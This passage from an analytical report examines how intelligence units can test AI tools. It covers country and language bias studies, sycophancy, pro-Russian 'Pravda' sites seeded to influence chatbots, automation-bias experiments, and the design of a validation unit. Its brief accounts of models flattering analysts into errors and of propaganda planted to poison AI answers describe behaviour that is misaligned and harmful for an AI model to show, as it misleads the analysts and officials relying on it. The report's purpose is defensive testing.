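DeepSeek appeared neutral when it gave only scores, but showed bias when it also had to explain them. Gemini's penalties for China and Russia, by contrast, shrank when it had to give reasons. Testing a model on scores alone is therefore the wrong test for a unit that will use it to write explained assessments. Chupilkin used only two policies, with ten runs for each combination of policy and country, so the exact sizes of the gaps may not carry over to other subjects.

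A swap shows that the name changed the answer, but not whether the change was a mistake. Russia's support for a shared cyber-reporting system is arguably a good reason to worry about who will read the reports. Claude's penalties were largest on that policy, which is consistent with that concern. Gemini's penalty of 48.5 points for Russian support of a customs platform is much harder to defend.

Testers can avoid disputes over whether a difference is bias by choosing questions whose answers can't depend on the country. "Do these five reports agree on when the convoy left?" has the same answer whether the convoy is Russian or Norwegian, so a consistent difference between the model's answers is an error. Testers should also change the names of towns and officers, or the model may recognise the real case. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that models tested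 on historical events sometimes detected the inconsistency when the country labels were swapped.

Salnikov and colleagues also found that simply telling a model to be unbiased had a limited effect. When the country is irrelevant, replacing its name with "Country A" before giving the model the text may work better.

### Which way do models lean?

The best-known test of foreign-policy leanings comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests seven models on 66,473 questions, made by inserting different countries into 400 expert-written scenarios. In a typical question, a country has lost a border dispute and must either accept the result or send in troops.

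When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended force that often to China, India or Russia. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that advice across eight models was more escalatory for the United States, Britain and France. All the questions in the original study were in English, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

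Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios have no correct answers, which limits how much intelligence analysts can learn from them. They asked what a country should do, but analysts mostly need to predict what it will do. A model that advises Russia to show restraint might also play Russia too mildly in a planning exercise, but analysts would have to compare the model's output with Russia's actual behaviour to find out.

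Choi and colleagues asked four models to vote as each permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 failed draft resolutions, then compared the answers with the real votes. A model scored +1 if it voted for a draft that the country had opposed, −1 for the reverse, and +0.5 or −0.5 for errors involving abstentions.

| Country | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
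| United States | +16.0 | +21.0 | +24.5 | +22.3 |
| Britain | +20.2 | +21.3 | +19.8 | +13.2 |
| France | +17.2 | +19.0 | +17.0 | +13.5 |
| China | −30.0 | +9.2 | +4.0 | +7.0 |
| Russia | −30.0 | +1.8 | −4.8 | +1.5 |

All four models overstated how supportive the Western members were, and GPT-4o-mini also greatly overstated how hostile China and Russia were. An analyst who used any of them to predict a vote would tend to expect too much Western support. The small scores for Russia can hide many errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A score of +1.8 could come from two mistakes or from forty. A unit should therefore report errors in each direction separately. It should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as that each country votes as it did on the last draft about the same conflict. If the rule does better, the unit has no reason to use the model.

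The baseline can be debatable too. In another test, Choi and colleagues took a resolution that had passed, told the models that a single veto had blocked it, and asked who was responsible. Mistral named Russia almost 90% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini named the United States about 60% of the time. The researchers count every answer as bias against the country named, because no country had vetoed the resolution. But Russia, with the Soviet Union before it, has cast more vetoes than any other member, so it is a reasonable guess. Each country's share of real vetoes would be a fairer baseline.

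Models' leanings also vary with the conflict. *Poli-Bias* (2026) scores models on an index of uneven treatment, and the average was 5.3 for China and Taiwan but 2.9 for Ethiopia and Eritrea. Two large Qwen3.5 models scored especially high on conflicts involving China. A unit that covers the Horn of Africa therefore learns little from a test about Taiwan, and should build a test from the subjects it covers.

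### The language of the question

Analysts can test whether a model's answers change with the language of the question. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each, which produced 67,200 answers. Half the statements favoured Russia's case and half Ukraine's. He subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones to get a balance between −100 and +100.

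The balance favoured Ukraine in every language: −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin matched languages to countries and found that countries whose languages had balances less favourable to Ukraine also tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (r = 0.57) and to give Ukraine less aid (r = −0.71).

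He suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text, but he did not trace it there. Poor performance in a language could explain part of the pattern. If a model handles Sango badly, its answers may move towards the middle of the scale for both sets of statements, which would shrink the balance without any Russian influence. Testers could test this by adding simple factual statements in each language and checking whether accuracy also falls.

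Some models answer much more consistently across languages than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss ballot questions to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 98% of the time, Claude 94%, Llama 58% and Mistral 50%. The direction of the shift also varies by model. According to *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), Llama-4 may take a more coercive line in Turkish than in English, while Gemini 3.1 Pro may become more cooperative. An analyst therefore can't apply the same correction to every model's answers in Turkish.

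*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that changing the language moved models on a political map but usually left them closest to the same ideology. As a precaution, analysts can ask important questions in both English and the language of the sources, then read the original sources wherever the answers differ. The language of the documents a system retrieves also matters. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* cites earlier work on territorial disputes in which retrieving documents in only one language increased geopolitical bias, while retrieving them in several languages gave the most consistent answers.

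### Agreeing with the analyst

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user has stated. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Post-training is a likely cause, since people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with. The direction of the bias depends on the user, so analysts won't find it if their test prompts never include a user's view.

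To measure it, a tester can take 100 questions with known answers and ask each one three times, in separate sessions. The first prompt gives no view, the second states the correct view, and the third states a wrong one. These results are invented:

| View stated in the prompt | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Correct | 90 |
| Wrong | 60 |

If analysts are right 70% of the time and always state their view, the model's average accuracy would be 81% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60%), slightly better than the 80% it achieves when they state no view. But when the analyst is wrong, stating a view doubles the model's error rate from 20% to 40%. Average accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has become worse at catching the analyst's mistakes.

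A request can imply a view without stating it. For example, "Summarise the evidence that the general has left the capital" encourages a one-sided answer. The analyst should ask where the general is and save the reply before mentioning a theory.

### Falsehoods planted on the web

Some distortion is deliberate. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of websites, now usually called the Pravda network, that spreads pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports the American Sunlight Project's warning that the network appeared to be aimed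 more at chatbots than at human readers.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false narratives. In March 2025 it reported that the chatbots repeated false claims from the pro-Russian Pravda network in 33% of answers, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal, disputes the size of the problem. In April 2025, its researchers repeatedly put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, collecting 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but just four of those used the site to support a falsehood. The study criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, choosing obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and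 counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation.

The lower figure is also weak because it comes from only 13 prompts, all in English. Both tests used chatbots with web search. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page found it while answering, so the citations don't show whether the network's text is in the training data.

The researchers blame "data voids", subjects that reliable sources barely cover. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from narrow questions, for instance about biological laboratories in Armenia. Intelligence analysts ask such questions far more often than the general public, so their rate could well be higher than 5%. A hostile state can also fill a void on purpose, so the two explanations can overlap.

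A unit can measure how much an adversary's propaganda affects its model by collecting false claims the adversary is spreading about the subjects the unit covers, then asking the model about them with web search on and off. Testers should record separately whether the model repeats, flags or refutes each claim. They should also include false claims they have just made up. If the model accepts those as readily as the adversary's, it accepts false claims on the subject in general, and filtering out propaganda sites won't help much.

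### Past assessments as the standard of neutrality

An agency's own archive holds decades of finished analysis on the right subjects, but its use as a source of correct answers can be contested. In February 2026, the CIA retracted or revised 19 products, citing poor tradecraft and a lack of political independence. The CIA (2026) released redacted versions of three, which covered women's role in white violent extremist radicalisation (October 2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (January 2015), and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (July 2020). Lyngaas noted that these came from the Biden, Obama and Trump administrations respectively.

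Critics objected to both the process and the verdict. Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued in a statement from his office, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), that professionals should make such judgments, not a politically appointed board. Brian O'Neill, a retired senior CIA executive, read the three papers and found clear judgments, cited reporting and no policy advocacy. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, he argues that a politically sensitive topic is not evidence of bias.

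The public can't settle the dispute, because 16 of the 19 products remain unreleased and the CIA's statement doesn't identify the faulty passages in the other three. But anyone who trains or tests a model on the archive has to take a side, either keeping the products as examples of sound analysis or accepting the board's view and removing them. Nineteen documents would hardly affect a large model, but they could greatly affect a tool that learns from past review decisions to flag biased drafts. It might learn to flag drafts about contraception instead of faulty reasoning.

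A swap test would reveal whether a tool objects to a draft because of its subject. The tester takes a draft about a shortage of contraceptives, replaces them with antibiotics, adjusts the details that depend on the change, and checks whether the tool still objects. Where events have settled a question, they are a better source of correct answers for scoring the tool than earlier judgments. Where events can't settle it, as with whether a paper is politically neutral, reviewers with different political views could label the same papers without seeing each other's answers. The unit should then publish how often they disagreed, and give the tool's score both with and without the disputed papers.

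## Do people trust AI outputs too much or too little?

Careful testing of a model does little good if analysts trust its outputs when they are wrong or reject them when they are right. In 2003, faults in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification helped to cause two accidents that killed three people. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), established practice was to default to the automated settings. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

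Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output despite good reason to accept it. Kahn and colleagues sort decisions into four outcomes:

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
| Person overrules it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

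Analysts rely on a model well if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A unit has to measure both, because an analyst who always agrees with the model will follow it every time it is right but never catch its errors. Surveys of how much people trust AI don't measure either of these.

Automation bias also includes errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. If staff left the Minab school's entry unchecked because they expected Maven to flag old intelligence, they made this kind of error.

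An organisation can also cause overreliance through its rules. If standing orders tell staff to accept a model's output, the fault lies with whoever wrote the orders. Kahn and colleagues take a similar view of Lavender, the Israeli targeting program. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they think early reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

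### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 members of the public in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

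People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after getting its advice about 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the strongest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

The 16% is less certain than the other figures because few participants had a strong background in AI. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. The study's only result on correctness covers people who had done badly in practice. Among those with little background in AI, about half the relevant switches corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

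Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Of all trials on the easier rounds, including those where the AI's advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. For only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

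Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The description had little effect on the comparison group.

The study reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. This result looks doubtful because the trial totals seem to include every easy round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, four ninths of them with AI advice, which would produce about 524 trials, and the study counts 516. The public's total of 1,592 is also close to the expected 1,560. If rounds with agreement were included, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice,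 and the true rate of aversion could be much lower.

Both experiments also make trusting the AI look worse than it would be with a good model. The researchers assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so the AI was right about half the time, even when they described it as extensively tested. Members of the public got only about half the practice rounds right, as they would have by guessing. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to follow an adviser with a good reputation, but the AI in the experiment didn't deserve the reputation the researchers gave it.

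West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, but the study can't establish this. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The study adjusts for practice scores and background in AI, but other differences between the groups could still explain the result.

None of these people were intelligence analysts. An analyst may have hours to make a judgment, can consult other sources and may have to defend the result to colleagues. But a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong conclusion, while a label on an aircraft comes with no argument. The results are good evidence that people differ in how they use advice, but they don't reliably show how often analysts accept a chatbot's mistakes.

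### When a person and an AI do worse together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis spanning many kinds of task. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. By this comparison, a team that outperforms the person alone still falls short if the AI alone would have done better.

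A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose an analyst overrules 60% of an AI's wrong labels but also 10% of its right ones. There are only two possible labels, so overruling a wrong one always corrects it. The results for 100 vehicles are:

| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the analyst | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong labels the analyst corrects | 24 | 6 |
| Right labels the analyst spoils | 6 | 9 |
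| Right with the analyst | 78 | 87 |

The same analyst behavior improves the weaker AI's results and worsens the stronger one's. This fits the meta-analysis, in which combining people with AI was most promising where people alone outperformed AI alone. A unit that upgrades its model should therefore retest the analyst and model together, since a review step that used to help may now make results worse.

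Human review can be worth having even if it lowers average accuracy. This would be the case if each of the six errors the analyst corrects would have led to a strike, while the nine new ones would only delay a report.

Human-AI combinations often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative tasks, according to a press release from MIT Sloan (2024). Analysts do both when they decide whether a vehicle is a launcher and then list other explanations for its presence, which is closer to a creative task. However, the average mixes many different tasks and AI systems, and the experiments predate current models, so it can't predict how a particular unit will perform.

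### Anchors and favoured explanations

The aircraft task required only one quick answer, but in a written assessment, an early AI output can influence everything that follows. Anchoring happens when a first number or idea pulls later estimates towards it. An analyst who would have put the chance of a launcher at 55% might settle on 75% after seeing a detector's score of 0.94. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

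Both problems are much older than AI. Richards Heuer's 1999 book on the psychology of analysis deals with them, and *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) calls the book the canonical training course for CIA and other intelligence analysts. *Trust Calibration as a Function of the Evolution of Uncertainty* (2022) summarises several habits Heuer described, such as favouring hypotheses that seem to have the most data behind them and treating evidence of uncertain accuracy as either wholly true or wholly false.

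AI can make these habits worse. An analyst who suspects that a general has fled can ask a language model for supporting evidence and get twenty items within a minute. The list will look impressive, although an equally long one might exist for the opposite view. A sycophantic model adds to the problem because it tends to agree with the analyst.

Heuer also warned that impressions persist after the evidence for them is discredited. If a summary wrongly states that the general has left the capital, correcting the error may not change how the analyst has interpreted every later report about him.

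A model can also narrow the range of explanations before the analyst begins. Pfaff lists generating hypotheses among the once exclusively human tasks that AI now performs. If a model offers three explanations for a troop movement, an analyst may compare those three carefully and never think of a fourth.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The usual defence is a structured analytic technique, a set procedure that makes analysts write out their reasoning so that others can check it. The best known is Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses and the relevant evidence, then marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

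Here is an invented matrix for a vehicle at a snowy depot:

| Evidence | Launcher | Crane | Inflatable decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels it "launcher" | C | C | C |
| Intercepted call mentions "long vehicles" | C | C | C |
| No missile support trucks nearby | I | C | C |
| Deep tyre tracks behind it | C | C | I |

The detector's "launcher" label is consistent with all three hypotheses, because this detector often mistakes cranes for launchers and an adversary would design a decoy to fool it. The label therefore can't help the analyst choose between the hypotheses in this matrix. The crane ranks first because no evidence counts against it.

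The analyst should then ask how much the conclusion depends on any single item of evidence. If the support trucks were inside a shed, the third row would no longer count against a launcher, and the launcher and crane hypotheses would tie. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) found the same weakness in a demonstration matrix about who hijacked a ship, the Aegean II. The matrix had evidence against both hypotheses, and removing observations easily changed the result.

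The matrix also doesn't record how strongly evidence supports or contradicts a hypothesis. If a detector labels 90% of launchers and 30% of cranes "launcher", that label is three times as likely for a launcher as for a crane, so it gives some support to the launcher hypothesis. Marking both cells C (consistent) loses that information. Similarly, marking both a weak contradiction and a decisive one I (inconsistent) loses the difference between them.

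Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) makes reasoning easier to inspect, but little evidence shows that it makes conclusions more accurate. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared two groups of working intelligence analysts. One group had trained in ACH and used it, while the other used no particular method. The ACH group was slightly less accurate. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts. A unit with a difficult question may therefore get a more accurate answer by asking several analysts for separate estimates than by having one analyst fill in an ACH matrix.

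### When a language model fills in the matrix

Language models can produce an ACH matrix on request. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models generate hypotheses, includes the matrix among its structured skills, along with checking assumptions and assuming a different outcome occurred, then working backwards to its causes.

A matrix with five hypotheses and 40 pieces of evidence has 200 cells, each requiring a small judgment. A person might need a day to fill it in and would have to consider how every item could fit every hypothesis. A model can fill it in within a minute, and the analyst may then look only at the totals. If the model gets 5% of the cells wrong, it makes ten errors. When the leading hypothesis has three items against it and the next has five, two errors can produce a tie.

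Repeated reporting can also distort the totals. If 30 reports repeat one shopkeeper's claim and the model gives each report its own row, every hypothesis the claim contradicts gets 30 marks against it. The analyst should therefore group the rows by original source before counting them.

An analyst can test a machine-made matrix by filling in 20 cells without seeing the model's entries and comparing the two. Rerunning the prompt with the hypotheses in a different order also helps, since the order shouldn't affect the entries. Any cells that decide between the top two hypotheses are worth checking against the original report.

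The meta-analysis suggests a better use for the model, though nobody appears to have tested it on intelligence analysts. The model could propose extra hypotheses and search the archive for evidence against the analyst's preferred hypothesis. The analyst would still do the comparison by filling in the cells, so a bad suggestion would waste only a few minutes.

### Delegation and speed

Handing over the matrix raises the question of what an analyst can properly delegate. *AI and expertise*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes intelligence itself as delegation. Martin, the counterintelligence analyst who wrote it under a pen name, points out that policymakers can't attend another government's deliberations or watch its missile sites, so they delegate both collecting information and making sense of it to an intelligence service.

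On that view, an analyst who gives work to a model is passing on a task that someone else delegated to them. Having a model translate may leave the analyst's judgment largely intact if someone checks the important passages. But an analyst who has a model choose between hypotheses is handing over much of what the policymaker wanted from the analyst.

Time pressure makes this more tempting. In the same journal, *Judgment Under tempo* by Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward speed and easily readable products, and can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He thinks these pressures rarely cause an immediate error. If he is right, a unit could speed up for months, see no rise in known mistakes and wrongly conclude that it had lost nothing.

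His remedy is for analysts to make their "posture choice" explicit. One way to do this is to label each product a quick look or a full assessment and state which checks the analyst skipped. An officer who receives a quick look at a ship's cargo would then know to ask for more analysis before sending troops to board it.

### Which rules for review have evidence behind them?

Sensible remedies can fail. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee AI systems, tested an intervention that made no significant difference. Participants answered 73% of questions correctly with it and 74% without it. The group with the intervention did slightly worse in the first of two waves, but not in the second. A unit should therefore test its own review rules rather than assume they work.

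Many people recommend that analysts record their own estimate before seeing the AI's. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, but neither included a group that saw the advice first, so the results don't show whether it helps. Recording an estimate first should reduce anchoring on the AI's answer, but could make analysts cling to their own. It is still worth doing, because without that record nobody can tell whether the AI changed the analyst's mind, or whether the change was for the better.

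Some indirect evidence supports showing the model's error history beside its output. The cadets paid attention to how much testing an adviser had supposedly had. But that description bore no relation to the adviser's accuracy, so a misleading record would probably influence analysts too. An impressive record can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The most useful display would give the error rate for the conditions at hand, such as snow, and examples of typical mistakes.

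The same finding supports planting known errors, because analysts who almost never see a mistake may stop looking for them. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into luggage X-rays. If analysts catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 46% and 72%. The unit should also plant surprising outputs that are correct, or it will reward analysts for rejecting everything. Planted material needs a reliable tag so that someone can remove it before a report goes out.

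Random checks have a firmer basis because sampling theory applies regardless of the analysts' psychology. They measure the error rate but catch few individual mistakes. A unit that randomly checks 5% of its outputs will, on average, miss 95% of the errors. High-stakes outputs therefore need their own checks in addition to the random sample.

To match the depth of checking to the stakes, a unit can compare the cost of a check with the harm it is likely to prevent. A check is worthwhile when:

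> chance of an error × chance the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

If 10% of outputs are wrong and a 30-minute check catches 60% of the errors, checking saves time on average when a missed error would create more than 500 minutes of work. A mistake in a background note may create less work than that, but a mistake in a target file can kill people, and no reasonable saving in analyst hours would justify that.

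The person checking an output must also be able to find the error. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the best defences against automation bias make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Asking a model to explain itself is therefore a poor substitute for reading the original cable.

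### When checking costs more than the AI saves

Independent verification takes time, which is usually what the AI was supposed to save. Suppose an analyst has to summarise 40 reports. Reading them takes five minutes each, and writing the summary takes another 40 minutes. A model can draft it with five minutes of the analyst's time, producing 30 claims that cite 20 of the reports. The figures are invented:

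| Method | Analyst's time |
|---|---|
| Read everything and write the summary without AI | 240 minutes |
| Use the AI draft unchecked | 5 minutes |
| Check all 30 claims, at three minutes each | 95 minutes |
| Check the claims and read the 20 uncited reports | 195 minutes |
| Read all 40 reports, then check the claims at 90 seconds each | 250 minutes |

Most of the time an analyst saves by using AI comes from not reading the reports. Checking the model's claims still leaves much of that time saved, but won't reveal an important fact that the model left out. Reading the reports the model didn't cite would catch some of these omissions, but would use up most of the time saved. An analyst who wants to know the material as well as they would have without AI would be quicker not using it.

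Even a partly checked AI summary may be an improvement when there is too much material for anyone to read. With 40,000 reports, the realistic alternative is to leave most of them unread. The analyst can use the summary to find reports worth reading and then base the judgment on those.

A faster model won't remove the delay if checking is the slow part. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* says machines can find correlations in seconds, while validating the sources and approving the result can take hours or days. Some of that time may be needless bureaucracy. But if a model doubles the number of drafts and the unit has the same number of reviewers, either each draft gets half as much review or half the drafts wait.

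## What would a dedicated AI validation unit have to do?

Some checks make little sense for each analyst to do separately. In *National Security Space Programs* (2026), Brett Markham, deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Congress that the imagery part of Maven had over 30,000 active users and had produced millions of detections. The NGA analyses satellite imagery and runs that part of Maven. Markham said the software had cut the time needed to detect an object by as much as 80% in some cases, but he gave no error rate. Users need to know how often it is wrong in snow or under cloud, but few have the time or the images to find out, so a dedicated unit could measure this once for all of them.

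Validation means testing whether a system is good enough for a stated use, under the conditions of that use. The unit would therefore approve software only for specific uses.

### Knowing what is in use

The unit needs a register of AI systems because it can't test a system it doesn't know about. In the case of the Chinese ship, a register could have shown at once whose chatbot the analyst had used. Each entry should give the system's version, the person responsible for it, the date of its last test and its permitted uses. For example, a chatbot may be approved to translate a ship's manifest but not to infer what is in the containers.

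NGA made its chief AI officer responsible for an inventory of AI programmes, but such a list can easily miss models that troops build for themselves. *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025) describes a system called GAMBLER that lets teams in the field create new imagery models in hours or days instead of months. Nobody could fully validate every one of these models. The register could give them provisional entries that expire after a few weeks and allow only low-risk uses, such as choosing which images to open first.

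### Secret tests, repeated after every change

Developers should never see the test cases, or they could train a detector on them. Even if they see only the scores, they can pick a version that did well by chance. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a detector that each really find 88% of launchers, and the unit tests each version on 200 launcher images. If chance affects each version's score independently, the best will typically score about 92%, and the vendor will advertise that one. The unit can limit the number of attempts, report only a pass or a fail, and confirm each pass on fresh images.

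Keeping test images secret has a drawback when targets are rare, because the developers can't train on any launcher image that the unit withholds. No split between training and testing is clearly right, but the agency should choose one before the developers have used all the images.

A change to the model, the prompt, the alert threshold or the documents a system searches can change its error rate. Repeating the full test every time would overwhelm the unit, so it should run the old and new versions on the same cases and look at where they differ. Suppose the old version finds 176 of 200 launchers and the new one finds 160. The old version found 18 launchers that the new one missed, and the new one found two that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split that lopsided about once in 2,500 tests. Testers can then check what the 18 lost launchers have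 in common.

The unit also needs to know when a system has changed. The June 2026 White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Notice of any such change should go to the testers as well as the contracts office. The unit may also catch unannounced changes by running the same short set of questions every morning.

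### Logging errors and scoring old judgments

An error log is little use if it only collects reports. The analyst's note about Minab, for example, never reached commanders. Each report has to reach someone who can correct the faulty entry, and whoever wrote any product that relied on it, so the log has to record which products used which outputs. Analysts also have to be able to admit, without harming their careers, that they trusted a wrong output, or they will keep quiet.

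The White House memorandum defines "AI incident response" broadly enough to cover ordinary malfunctions as well as attacks, but never uses the term outside its definitions. Any duty to log errors would have to come from its classified annex or from other rules.

The unit should draw a random sample of judgments about the future whose deadlines have passed and have someone who didn't write them decide what happened. Suppose 80 judgments used the word "likely" and 56 of the events occurred. The rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 79%, which falls within the American definition of "likely" as 55% to 80%. The unit could score judgments made with and without AI separately, but analysts may use AI for the harder questions, which would skew the comparison. Randomly choosing which routine questions get AI help would make it fair.

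An official told Hughes and colleagues that AI could estimate the accuracy of past judgments. AI could help by searching an archive for what happened after each judgment, provided a person confirms each outcome.

### The power to suspend

The unit should be able to suspend one use of a system while leaving the others running, because a unit that can only advise will often lose the argument to a commander who wants the tool immediately. The head of the agency could overrule a suspension, but only in writing, with a reason and an end date, so that there is a record of who accepted the risk.

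Every approved use also needs a fallback, such as a list of priority sites that analysts can search by hand. Without a fallback, suspending a detector would leave nobody watching those sites, so officials would be reluctant to suspend one.

### Why graders disagree

A validation unit may also want to grade whole products, for instance to see whether a drafting tool improves them. ICD 203 provides a scale, but people apply it inconsistently. In *Better Together*, published in 2019, Alexandru Marcoci, Mark Burgman and colleagues had 15 raters use a rubric based on ICD 203 to grade 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual raters' grades had poor reliability despite training, so a report's grade depended heavily on who read it, but averages across groups of raters had good to excellent reliability. The researchers recommended at least three raters for each product and expected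 real problems to be harder to grade than the hypothetical ones.

A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, if r is the reliability of one rater and their errors are independent:

> Reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.4, three raters have a reliability of 0.67 and six have 0.80. To tell whether a new tool improved a product's grade by half a point, a unit will therefore need several raters for each product, and many products.

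Using an AI as the grader would save a lot of that labour, but human disagreement makes the AI hard to test. With r at 0.4, even an AI that measured true quality perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.63 (√0.4) with a single rater's grades. If the unit compared the AI's grades with one senior officer's, it might reject a good grader, or adjust the AI until it matched that officer's preferences. The unit should compare the AI's grades with the average of several raters' grades.

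Running one model six times isn't equivalent to using six raters, because repetition evens out random variation but not a consistent bias, such as one toward long, fluent drafts. The unit can test the model more directly by planting a fault in half of 100 sound products, for example by deleting a caveat about a source or changing "probably" to "very likely". It can then count how many faulty products the model marks down, and how many sound ones.

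Agreement between graders doesn't make a judgment true, so the unit should keep product grades separate from scores against outcomes.

### Two systems go through the unit

The figures in this illustration are invented. An agency wants to use a launcher detector to choose which satellite image tiles an analyst opens, and a language model to summarise cables so that analysts can decide which to read in full.

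The unit and the agency agree on pass marks in writing before any testing, because people who have already seen a result can usually find a reason to accept it. The marks depend on how the agency will use the model. For example, the agency receives a million tiles each week and can spare about eight hours to check false alarms. At 30 seconds each, that allows roughly 1,000 false alarms, or a false positive rate of 0.1%. To pass, the model's whole 95% confidence interval must meet the mark, which in this case means falling below 0.1%.

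| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers found, no snow | 176 of 200 (88%) | 83–92% | above 80% |
| Launchers found, snow | 130 of 200 (65%) | 58–71% | above 80% |
| Empty tiles wrongly flagged | 30 of 50,000 (0.06%) | 0.04–0.09% | below 0.1% |
| Cable summaries with a serious error | 6 of 300 (2%) | 0.9–4.3% | below 5% |
| Attack warnings that the summary kept | 138 of 150 (92%) | 87–95% | above 90% |

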